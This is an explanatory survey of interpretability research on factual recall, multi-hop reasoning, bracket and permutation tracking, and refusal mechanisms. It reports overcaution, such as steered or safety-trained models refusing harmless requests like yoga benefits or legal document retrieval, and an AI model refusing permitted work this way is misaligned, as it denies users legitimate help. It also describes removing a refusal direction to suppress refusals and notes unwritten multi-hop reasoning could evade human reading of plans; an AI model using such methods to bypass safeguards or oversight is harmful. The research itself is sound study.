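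### Looking up an athlete's sport

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to explain that recognition step in a series of posts on factual recall. The team picked 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players whose sport Pythia-2.8B predicted with more than 50% probability. One part of a name rarely identifies the sport, so the model has to combine "Michael" with "Jordan" before it can recall which sport he played.

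The team then simplified the model piece by piece while checking that it still named the right sport. In the first two layers, attention combines the parts of the name at the name's last token. For names of two tokens, this is little more than adding a vector for the first name to a vector for the surname. Five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons in total then turn the combined name into a representation from which a linear classifier can read the sport. Much later, attention carries the sport to the end of the prompt, mainly through one head in layer 16. Replacing this last stage with a linear classifier built from that head's weights reduced accuracy only from 100% to 98%. The team could also read the sport, with little loss of accuracy, when the model saw only the name, as the enrichment account predicts.

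Joining the parts of the name and reading out the sport are simple operations that work the same way for every athlete. The knowledge lies in the five layers between them, which still identified the sport 86% of the time after the simplifications. Google DeepMind's team tested two hypotheses about how those layers work.

The simpler hypothesis was that individual neurons detect whole names. A neuron would fire when "Michael" and "Jordan" occur together and output everything the model knows about Jordan. If so, the five layers would not need each other's results, and the same neurons would matter for every fact about Jordan. But cutting the connections between the layers hurt performance. The team also removed neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts. The effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated. The one exception was a moderate correlation between the year Jordan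 was drafted into the NBA and the year he appeared in the Olympics.

The other hypothesis was that early layers scramble the names and later layers look up the results. The parallelogram constraint also applies to names, so a simple neuron that fires for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan must also fire for Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. Scrambling would remove this problem by giving each full name a representation unrelated to those of similar names.

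The early MLPs break up the additive structure of names, by about 60 to 70% on the team's measure. But the sport also became readable fairly gradually from layer to layer, and known names produced larger MLP outputs than unknown ones. If the layers only scrambled names, they would carry no readable information about sport and would treat known and unknown names alike. The team thinks a partial version of the hypothesis may be true but found it extremely hard to test, because almost any result fits some mixture of scrambling and lookup.

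One neuron did have a recognisable role. It is more active for a random baseball player than for a random athlete from another sport about 89% of the time, and removing it raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But it also fires on unrelated text, such as the word "External" in Wikipedia's "External links". The team judged that it had mostly failed at its ambitious goal. It had found where the lookup happens and ruled out some simple mechanisms, but could not explain how the five layers get from a name to a sport.

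### Whether a lookup has steps to explain

That failure might reflect poor tools. Google DeepMind's team suggested another reason in its next post, arguing that a pure lookup has no meaningful intermediate steps.

The argument starts from the definition of pure memorisation, in which known cases don't help with new ones except by showing how common each answer is. Researchers usually explain a circuit by describing its intermediate results in terms of properties that many inputs share, such as a vertical edge in an image. If such a property were available to the network before the lookup and helped to predict the answer, it would also help with new cases, so the task would not be pure memorisation.

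The remaining intermediate results are either shared properties that don't help, such as "the first name is George", or arbitrary mixtures of individual cases. A neuron might represent "3 × LeBron James + 1 × Aaron Judge + ...", which is just a table of the neuron's activity for each athlete. The network adds up thousands of these tables, which training has adjusted until the totals are correct. Any network can be described this way on a finite set of inputs. Researchers can hope to find a shorter description when a task has general rules, but the team expects none for pure memorisation.

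The conclusion follows from the definition, so the main doubt is how many real facts fit it. The team puts many of them in a middle category, "memorisation with rules of thumb". For English plurals, for example, adding "s" usually works, but a speaker has to memorise "children". Recalling athletes' sports is close to pure memorisation, but a probe that sees only the last part of a name does better than an uninformed guess, and a name's cultural origin may offer further hints. Researchers could reasonably look for the rules of thumb inside a model, even if the exceptions remain a lookup table. The argument also allows for structure in how the tables are organised, and it doesn't apply to the steps before and after the lookup, which the team explained.

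A table has no entry for an unfamiliar name, so the model must either guess or detect that the entry is missing. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Without its chat format, Haiku completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", a plausible guess. As an assistant, it responds that it can't find a record of anyone by that name. Features for "can't answer" are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for known people and known answers suppress them. When the researchers activated the known-answer features on the Batkin question, Haiku answered with a seemingly random sport.

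This check works for many names but relies on a heuristic, since a model can recognise a name without being able to recall the requested fact. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. Many of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity, so Lindsey and colleagues caution that they have found only part of the mechanism.

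### Facts in the subject's vector

The athlete study found the facts in MLP layers, but a network can also store facts in the vectors that represent their subjects. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with 2 to 16 relations. Because the facts were random, the models could learn them only by memorising them.

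After training, each subject's vector s contained all of its answers at once. For every relation r, the researchers could find a single linear map W that recovers the answer for any subject:

s · W(r) ≈ a(s, r)

Here a(s, r) is the vector for the correct answer. The MLP selects the answer that matches the relation in the prompt. To test this, Ravfogel and colleagues froze the trained MLP, made up a new set of random facts and calculated subject vectors that would encode them in the same format. The frozen MLP reached substantial accuracy on the new facts. It had learned a procedure for selecting answers that did not depend on which facts the vectors held, although the facts themselves were still memorised.

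Storing facts this way saves space. The researchers prove that, for R relations and N subjects, the length of the vectors needs to grow only in proportion to R · log N. In their experiments, vectors of 128 numbers were enough for 16 relations, but networks with fixed random subject vectors needed 512, because the rest of the network had to store the facts.

When the vectors were too short, 78 to 84% of the networks' errors were correct answers to a different question about the same subject, compared with 0.37% expected by chance. The subject head in Pythia that promotes "basketball" when the prompt asks for Michael Jordan's country pushes the model towards the same kind of error.

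Real language models have some of this structure. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the answer from a model's activity at the subject's last token. On a benchmark of facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, the top prediction was right 53 to 55% of the time in three models, compared with 14 to 18% for always choosing the most common answer. Predictions were best about three-quarters of the way through the layers, which suggests that large models build up the structure gradually. The researchers did not intervene on these models, so they have not shown that the models themselves retrieve answers with a linear map.

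Some relations are also easier to identify from a model's internal activity than others. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained probes to identify which of 16 relations a text expressed, using the contributions of individual attention heads just before the model named the second item. This is a different test because the probes identify the relation rather than the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 99% for "constellation" but only 40% for "part of". Probes were less precise for relations with many possible answers and for pairs of items that are related in several ways at once. One possible reason is that the model represents overlapping relations along overlapping directions, but the evidence is correlational and doesn't rule out other explanations. A linear account of recall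 may therefore work best for narrow relations.

### Combining two facts

A general system of recall should be able to use the answer to one question as the subject of another. A model can complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" by first recalling Texas and then its capital, but it could also have memorised a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

According to Lindsey and colleagues, Haiku finds the capital of the state containing Dallas in two ways at once. In their attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin", and a more direct path also runs from Dallas to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, taken from a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The second step therefore works on whichever state the first step supplies, at least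 for the states they tried. They selected this example from their successes, and their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Dallas, Texas and Austin also often appear together in ordinary text.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) removed that advantage by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on pairs of statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", always placing the two in separate documents. The models learned the facts and could usually work out where Russ's spouse was born if they wrote out their reasoning. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, even though their training included hundreds of worked examples of such questions about other people.

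The models could, however, combine the two invented facts if both appeared in the same document or prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with one from their original training. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite language.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for this uneven pattern in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 single facts about made-up symbols. They used 95% of the facts to build two-hop training questions and taught the remaining 5% only as single facts. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions when the second fact had appeared in other two-hop questions during training. When the second fact had appeared only alone, accuracy stayed near chance, however long training continued.

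In the Dallas example, the model has worked out "Texas" by layer 5, and the upper layers then have to find its capital. But suppose the model saw that fact in training only as a direct question about Texas. The lower layers can then look up "Austin" from the word "Texas", and the upper layers learn only to turn a finished answer into output. In the two-hop question, "Texas" emerges too late for the lower layers to use it. Zhang and colleagues found evidence for this. On single questions, a linear map almost perfectly reproduces everything the model does after layer 5. On two-hop questions, the fit at that layer is much worse because the model is still computing the answer.

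To fix this, the researchers made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so that the model runs the same layers twice. The second pass can then use an intermediate result to look up any fact that the first pass could look up from a word. The table shows the accuracy of this looped design. "New" means that a fact had never appeared in a two-hop training question.

| Architecture and data | First fact new | Second fact new | Both new |
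|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, symbols | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, symbols | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-style, real facts | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, real facts | 98% | 74% | 62% |

This account fits Balesni and colleagues' results fairly well. Their invented test facts had appeared only alone, whereas a model has probably used the origins of Python in many contexts before it encounters Kevin. The account may also explain why one of their remedies failed. They trained the first fact into Llama's earlier layers and the second into later ones, so that the facts were in the right order, but accuracy did not improve. The later layers had still learned the second fact from prompts that named its subject, not from an intermediate result.

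Balesni and colleagues study this question because it bears on oversight. If models could not combine even two facts without writing out the steps, they would have to write out any complicated plan, and people could read it. But failures on invented facts may understate what models can do with facts they learned in the ordinary way. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (January 2026), Greenblatt tested this with questions whose parts rarely occur together, such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death (86, so radon). Answering immediately, GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions right. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% and 34%, although Greenblatt could not switch off its reasoning directly and thinks there is a small chance that it did some reasoning that was not reported. On four-hop questions, every model was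 at or near chance.

Ravfogel and colleagues show that longer chains are hard because the number of answers per subject multiplies with each hop. With ten relations, a subject has ten one-hop answers, 100 two-hop answers and 1,000 three-hop answers. Their two designs for answering in a single pass either store this growing tree in each subject's vector or use an MLP whose width grows with the total number of facts. They also prove that no single-pass design can entirely avoid both requirements. If the model writes down each intermediate answer, a single layer is enough for any number of hops, because each written answer becomes new input that the model can look up like any other subject. Zhang and colleagues' loop does something similar without writing anything down.

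## Bracket matching and permutation tracking

A string of brackets is properly nested if every closing bracket matches an earlier opening one and nothing stays open, as in "(()())". A quick check is whether the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones. Every nested string passes, but so does "())(", whose third bracket closes nothing. Among all strings of 20 brackets, counting and checking the nesting give the same answer for 84%. They disagree only on strings that have equal totals but aren't properly nested. If the training data contain no such strings, a network can learn either method and get every training example right. Brackets are therefore a good test of whether knowing a network's mechanism helps predict its behavior on new inputs.

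### Same training score, different rules

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to label strings of up to 40 brackets as valid or invalid. The models differed in depth (one to three layers), number of attention heads, weight decay and random seed. Half of the training strings were properly nested, and the rest had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The researchers then tested the models on 1,000 strings that had equal numbers of each but were improperly nested.

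| String | Equal totals | Properly nested | Starts with "(" | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()()) | yes | yes | yes | training |
| (())) | no | no | yes | training |
|)( | yes | no | yes | new test |
| )()( | yes | no | no | new test |

Every model labelled at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. Of these models, 66 accepted all the new strings, as a model that counts brackets would. Another 28 rejected at least 90% of the new strings, which is close to the result of checking the nesting, though only three rejected them all. Twelve accepted the new strings that start with "(" and rejected those that start with ")". The rest fell in between.

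Those twelve models can't be relying on the first bracket for familiar strings, because they would then accept about half of the invalid ones. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the models learned to suppress it only on familiar data. All twelve are one-layer models trained without weight decay, the penalty that removes memorised answers in modular addition. With weight decay, every one-layer model ended up counting. So a heuristic can have no visible effect on familiar inputs and still determine the answer on unfamiliar ones.

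Counting is an exact, general algorithm for checking whether a string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. It is a heuristic only if the task is to check the nesting. The training data fit both tasks, and chance often determined which one a model learned. The share of new strings that a model rejected could change by more than 90 percentage points when only the order of the data or the starting weights changed.

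### Shortcuts through a sequence

A person can check nesting by reading from left to right and tracking the depth, the number of brackets still open. For "())(" the depth goes 1, 0, −1, 0, and the negative value reveals the error. Researchers call this state tracking because each symbol updates a state (here, the depth). This method takes one step per symbol, so a transformer that used one layer per step would run out of layers on a long string, unless it wrote out its reasoning.

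The nesting depth at any position is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. Attention can compute this difference at every position in parallel, and a later layer can check whether it is ever negative. None of the one-layer models learned to check the nesting, which may be because they lack that later layer.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, prove a much more general result. It covers "solvable" machines, which have a finite set of states Q and break down into two kinds of part: counters that wrap around like a clock, and simple memory units. A transformer can reproduce T steps of such a machine with a depth of

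O(|Q|² log |Q|)

where |Q| is the number of states. The length T does not appear in this formula, so longer sequences don't need more layers. They do need wider MLPs and allow for larger weights, and the proof constructs a network for a given T. That network is right about every sequence up to length T, but the theorem guarantees nothing beyond it.

### Two ways to track a permutation

Some machines can't be built from counters and memory units. One example is a machine that gives the final order of five cups after someone has repeatedly rearranged them. Counting how often each move occurs is not enough, because the same moves in a different sequence can produce a different order.

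A transformer can still save layers by grouping the moves. Carrying out four moves in turn has the same effect as combining the first two, combining the last two, and then combining the results:

a₀a₁a₂a₃ = (a₀a₁)(a₂a₃)

Each layer can double the number of moves combined so far, so seven layers are enough for 100 moves (2⁷ = 128).

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) investigated which strategies models learn. They generated a million sequences of 100 rearrangements, for three objects and for five, and trained models to give the objects' order after each rearrangement. They chose this task because many others, such as evaluating logical expressions, are equivalent to tracking rearrangements of five objects.

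Their main test was a form of patching. They changed the first move of a sequence, which changed the final order, and then restored the original activity in one layer, from the first position up to some later one. The number of positions they had to restore to recover the original answer shows how far information about the first move has travelled by that layer. That number should grow by one per layer if the model works move by move, and double with each layer if it combines moves in groups.

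The results fell into two clusters, neither of which matched the move-by-move method. Some models group the moves as described. Others first work out the parity of the final order, then use grouping to find the rest. Parity is whether a rearrangement takes an odd or even number of two-object swaps. To find it for a whole sequence, a model only has to count the odd moves, which attention can do in a few layers at any sequence length. Three objects have six possible orders, three of each parity, so knowing the parity leaves three possibilities. Consistent with this, probes on the parity-first models gave the right order a probability of about one third from around the second layer.

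Correctly computed parity never rules out the right answer, but it only narrows down the options, much as knowing the last digit of a sum does. The two types of model also differ in their attention heads. In parity-first models for three objects, one early head attended more to odd moves than to even ones at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, while no head in the models that only group did so at more than 3% of them.

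Both types of model are nearly perfect up to about the length they were trained on, then fail abruptly. The models that only group generally stay accurate on longer sequences, and they start getting the order and its parity wrong at the same length. Parity-first models still get the parity right at some lengths where they get the order wrong. Knowing the mechanism helps to predict both when a model will fail and what its errors will look like. In a smaller experiment, Li, Guo and Andreas trained five GPT-2 models on gradually longer sequences. All five handled 25 moves perfectly, but only the two without the parity step generalised to 50. The other three may have failed at the step that combines the information parity leaves undetermined, which the researchers describe as brittle and perhaps memorised.

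Pythia models pretrained on ordinary text tended to learn grouping alone, while those that started from random weights tended to use parity. GPT-2 models were split about evenly, and size made little difference. Some models learned different methods even though they differed only in the order of their training data. The researchers could also push models towards the parity method by first training them to predict parity. They caution that the patching patterns are necessary but not sufficient evidence for either algorithm, and that the exact mechanism is probably more complicated.

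### Sound and faulty bracket mechanisms

Language models that learn brackets from ordinary text and code seem to acquire both good and bad methods for closing them. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) gave seven models lines of code such as "print(str(str(454", which needs three closing brackets. Each model has separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing brackets, so it must choose among four tokens. All seven models are almost always right when the line needs one or two brackets. When it needs four, all four GPT-2 models score 0%, Llama2-7B scores 1%, Pythia-6.9B 83% and CodeLlama-7B 87%.

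The researchers measured how much each attention head and MLP neuron directly raises the logits of the four tokens. They called a mechanism sound if its component favoured the right token at least 70% of the time on more than one of the four tasks. Of CodeLlama's 1,024 heads, 27 reached 70% on a single task, six on two tasks and one on all four. That head favoured the right token almost every time, while the full model's accuracy averaged 96%.

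No neuron reached 70% on more than two tasks, because a neuron's activity only scales a fixed output. A neuron can promote one set of tokens when its activity is positive and another when it is negative, but it can't reorder the tokens within a set. One CodeLlama neuron's activity averages −1.04 when the code needs one bracket, which promotes the right token. When the code needs four, its activity averages 1.29, which promotes both the four-bracket and three-bracket tokens. Most components similarly promote wrong tokens along with the right one, and the model's answer depends on the sum of their contributions.

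If errors occur because faulty mechanisms outweigh sound ones, strengthening the sound ones should fix them. Rai, Moran and colleagues multiplied the output of the most reliable heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on both three and four brackets. Strengthening up to 60 heads brought every model to about 100% on every task, except for GPT-2 Small on four brackets, an exception the researchers could not explain. Strengthening 20 heads did little harm to general programming ability. CodeLlama's score on a standard test fell from 30.5% to 29.9%, and Llama2's rose from 11.6% to 17.1%. A similar method raised Pythia-6.9B's accuracy on multiplication from 14% to 35%.

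There is strong evidence that the right answer was already available inside the models, but much weaker evidence that the sound heads carry out a general algorithm. All the prompts use the same template and differ only in the number of brackets and a three-digit number that has no effect on the answer, so there were essentially four different problems. A head that had memorised one response for each would pass. The researchers acknowledge that their synthetic data may exaggerate how well the method works.

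### Predicting behaviour on unseen inputs

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues tested prediction directly by looking for signs of the nesting rule in their 270 models, using only familiar strings. They examined how each attention head distributes its attention weights across a string once the model has read all of it. In some heads, the weights separate the positions where the depth is negative from all the others. They called a head hierarchical if its weights did this on at least 80% of the strings that contained both kinds of position.

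Models with at least one hierarchical head were more likely to reject badly nested strings they had never seen. This was true even among models with the same depth and weight decay. In every multi-layer group whose members behaved differently from one another, at least three quarters of the models with a hierarchical head rejected at least as many of the new strings as the median model without one. One-layer models had no hierarchical heads and never learned to check the nesting.

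The heads don't always cause the behaviour they predict. When the researchers made every head spread its attention evenly, models with heads that consistently pick out negative depths got worse at rejecting the new strings, as expected. But models with a second type of hierarchical head, which attends to positions whose depth has the same sign as the final depth, got better. This second type is a sign that a model checks the nesting, but it seems to hinder the check. This conclusion is tentative, because changing all the heads at once can't isolate the effect of any single one.

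The same intervention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.5% on average, so an ablation study limited to those strings would have suggested that attention patterns hardly matter. Mechanisms also did not always work the same way on new strings, even in these tiny models. A quarter of the second type of head switched to picking out negative depths.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether individual answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct would be right. Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, starts from a known mechanism. For example, when a prompt mentions John and Mary and ends with "John gave a drink to", the model has to work out whether the answer, "Mary", is the first or the second name. The researchers located the activity that represents this position.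 To predict whether the model would answer a new prompt correctly, they copied this activity from the new prompt into several prompts that the model already answered correctly. If the model then gave the name in the expected position, it had probably computed the position properly for the new prompt, so they predicted a correct answer.

They compared this with the model's confidence in its answer and with a probe trained to recognise correct answers. The scores below are the probability that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For confidence, the table shows the best of four variants.

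| Task and change | Confidence | Probe at last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a name, names in another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Checking a price range, new currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Recalling facts, different examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice questions, added distractor | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, longer prompt | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

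Counterfactual simulation performed best in eight of the ten settings with changed inputs. Its lead was large for choosing names and checking prices, where researchers understand the mechanism well, and small for multiple-choice questions, which cover many subjects and share little beyond their format. On familiar inputs, simpler methods often did as well or better, so knowing the mechanism helped most when the inputs had changed.

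This prediction is narrower than the one for brackets. The researchers have to run the model on each new prompt before they can judge its answer, so they can flag a likely error but can't tell in advance which kinds of prompt will cause errors. Prediction is still weak for harder tasks. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) invites researchers to predict from a model's internal activity whether the model will still solve an olympiad mathematics problem after the problem changes. In early tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, a simple probe was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on internal signs of confidence was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

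### Many explanations for one network

All of this assumes that researchers can tell which mechanism a network uses. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, challenge that assumption with a network small enough to search exhaustively. It has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to do this, such as

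(a or b) and not (a and b)

(a and not b) or (b and not a)

The researchers first looked for circuits that compute XOR correctly on their own. They found 85, and on average each allowed 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. They then started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that could hold their intermediate values. Both algorithms fit perfectly, in a total of 159 ways. Each fit passed the standard causal test, in which changing a value in the algorithm and changing the matching activity in the network must have the same effect on the output.

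When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number but did not bring it down to one.

Sutter and colleagues raised a related objection in 2025. If the mapping from a network's activity to an algorithm's variables is flexible enough, it can fit almost any algorithm to the network. For example, if a layer only stores a and b, the mapping could compute XOR from them itself, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the layer had computed it.

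Interventions can rule out some false explanations of this kind. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied how language models predict sequences generated by a hidden process that moves between a few states. Information belonging to a candidate algorithm was readable in the earlier layers, but later computation didn't use it, so a probe alone would have been misleading. Interventions alone don't solve the problem either, because the explanations that Méloux and colleagues found had already passed a causal test.

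Méloux and colleagues themselves discuss the reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it helps people predict or control the network. This is persuasive for XOR, because the task has only four inputs and every valid explanation gives the same answers to all of them. It is less persuasive for brackets, where counting the brackets and checking their nesting both fit the training data but give different answers for "())(". Having multiple explanations matters for safety when they imply different behaviour on untested inputs. Huang and colleagues suggest that when two explanations do equally well under intervention, researchers should prefer the one that better predicts the model's answers.

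Another reply is to make the criteria stricter. Méloux and colleagues argue that choosing the simplest explanation isn't enough, because that would rule out a completely different account for having one extra node. They see more promise in combining several kinds of evidence and in requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states, including those the explanation leaves out. They accept that large language models may differ from their toy networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why. In a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

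Researchers can also test whether two models use the same algorithm without identifying it, as Sun and Toneva (2026) do in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They create variants of each model by altering parts that don't affect the task, then check whether the internal representations of one model's variants resemble each other more than they resemble the other model's. To calibrate the method, they built transformers that use six known procedures to decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four procedures sort the list, and two count to find duplicates. On a scale where 1 means the method can't distinguish two models, the average score was 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting. If the method works more widely, findings about a small model could carry over to a large one that shares its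 algorithm.

A single circuit can also contain more than one mechanism. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed sums with questions about which object is in which box. A standard method extracted one circuit for this mixture from Llama-3.1-8B, with a faithfulness of 0.92 on the sums and 0.70 on the boxes. A circuit extracted from the sums alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, so the combined circuit was not evidence that the model solves both tasks the same way. They also compared variants of the same task, such as sentences with two or three people. Each variant's circuit worked for the other in only 43 of 136 pairs.

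## How models decide to refuse

Like the bracket models, a model that learns to refuse could fit its training data with either of two rules. Developers train it on harmful requests paired with refusals and ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. The harmful requests also tend to sound alarming, so the model could learn to refuse requests that would lead to harm (a harm rule) or requests containing words that accompanied harm in training (a wording rule).

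The rules disagree only when the harm and the wording come apart.

| | Alarming words | Mild words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Both rules: refuse | Harm rule: refuse. Wording rule: answer |
| Harmless request | Harm rule: answer. Wording rule: refuse | Both rules: answer |

A model could refuse requests because they are harmful or because they contain alarming words. A safety test made up of blunt requests for weapons and polite requests for recipes can't distinguish these rules, because the harmful requests are also the ones that sound alarming. Distinguishing them requires requests like "How do I kill a frozen program?", which is harmless but sounds alarming, and "How can I move my grandmother's savings into my account without her noticing?", which is harmful but contains no alarming word. A model might also add a contribution from the harm to one from the words, much as language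 models add up separate contributions to recall a fact. It would then refuse bluntly worded harmful requests most often, mildly worded harmless ones least often, and the other two kinds at rates in between.

### One direction, then several

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the source of refusals in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They recorded the residual stream on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at the template tokens that separate the user's instruction from the reply. They then subtracted one average from the other:

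r = (mean activity on harmful instructions) − (mean activity on harmless instructions)

The researchers computed one vector for each layer and template token, then kept the one that controlled refusal best. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not help because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". When the researchers removed the vector's direction, the models refused far fewer harmful requests.

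One direction has a large effect on refusal across many topics, which looks like a general mechanism. But this effect doesn't show what the models respond to. The harmful instructions came from safety test sets and the harmless ones from a general collection, so the two groups probably differed in wording as well as in harm. In the yoga reply, adding r may have made the model represent yoga as harmful, or it may have made the model start a refusal and then supply a reason that fit.

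There are also other directions with the same effect. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for them by optimisation instead of averaging. They required that adding more of a direction should steadily increase refusal, and that removing it should leave answers to harmless requests unchanged. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families they found whole cones of such directions. A cone contains every combination

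λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with each λ at least 0 and not all of them 0

where the vectors b are perpendicular to one another. The λs can't be negative because moving backwards along a b would work against refusal. Every model they tested had cones of up to five dimensions, and the larger Qwen models seemed to support more dimensions than the smaller ones.

Several directions may belong to a single mechanism. Even perpendicular directions can influence each other through later layers, and when Wollschläger and colleagues removed one, the other became weaker in those layers. They therefore set a stricter test, in which removing either direction must leave the other's strength unchanged at every layer, and several directions passed. Each new direction affected refusal less than the earlier ones, and removing several together had a larger effect than removing one, as would be expected if they contributed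 separately. However, the researchers trained all the directions towards the same target answers, and they acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

Models also refuse for reasons other than safety, such as lacking an ability or not having enough information. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal and reports a different direction for each, with the safety categories closer to one another than to the rest. Yet steering along any of these directions gave much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core of features shared by all the categories, with category-specific features shaping how the model phrases its refusal. A shared core is compatible with either rule, because both harm and wording could activate it.

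### Harm and refusal as separate signals

To find out what contributes to refusal, researchers need cases where a model accepts a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used such cases to compare a model's activity at the last token of the user's instruction with its activity at the last token of the template that follows. Activity at the end of the instruction grouped requests by how harmful they were, while activity at the end of the template grouped them by whether the model went on to refuse.

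They extracted a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. Adding either one to a harmless request can produce a refusal, so they needed a test in which the two would have opposite effects. They appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". The model normally replies "No" for a harmless request. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

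The second half of this result is weaker than the first. In the comments on the researchers' blog post, also titled *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader pointed out that the refusal direction had produced the answer "No", which is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the direction mostly carries a signal to produce refusal words. But that signal would keep the answer at "No" whether or not the model now represented the request as harmful. The first half does not have this problem, because a signal to refuse would not explain the answer "Certainly".

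The harm signal also seems to depend less on wording than the refusal does. Zhao and colleagues used it to build a detector of unsafe requests, which performed about as well as Llama Guard 3 8B, a model trained for that task. When harmful requests were framed with persuasive arguments, the detector built from Qwen2's activity caught 75% of them and Llama Guard caught 17.8%. Retraining models to accept harmful instructions barely changed the signal. A model could also represent a request as harmless and still refuse it, so something besides detected harm must contribute to refusal.

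Harm detection may consist of several parts, because the harmfulness direction varied more across categories of risk than the refusal direction did. A model could therefore recognise fraud in many phrasings but be poor at recognising another kind of harm.

Models learn some of this detection before safety training. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, an exploratory report, takes harmfulness directions from saved stages of an open model's training and tests them on the finished chat model. Directions from late in pretraining, before the model had learned to act as an assistant, had modest effects. Directions from any later stage had much larger effects. Later training thus appears to build on a distinction between harmful and harmless text that the model has already partly learned. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together, and reports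 better safety with no loss of general ability. We would expect this result if a weak connection between the two signals had been causing failures.

### Refusals that follow the wording

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that safety training can itself create rules based on wording. They took harmful requests from a training set and had GPT-4o remove only the harmful intent. One request asked how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal sensitive documents from an office. The harmless version, which they call a refusal trigger, asked how to open the cabinet and retrieve the documents legally and securely. GPT-4o also wrote three paraphrases of each trigger. The loosest paraphrase in this example asked only how to obtain documents safely from an office.

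The researchers then took an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 8B, which rarely refused anything, and fine-tuned it to refuse the original harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of harmless requests that the model refused.

| Harmless request | Before training | Trained only on refusals | Refusals given one-fifth of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 3.6 | 100 | 71.4 |
| Close paraphrase | 3.2 | 100 | 70.6 |
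| Looser paraphrase | 3.2 | 99.6 | 64.3 |
| Loosest paraphrase | 2.0 | 96.4 | 45.4 |

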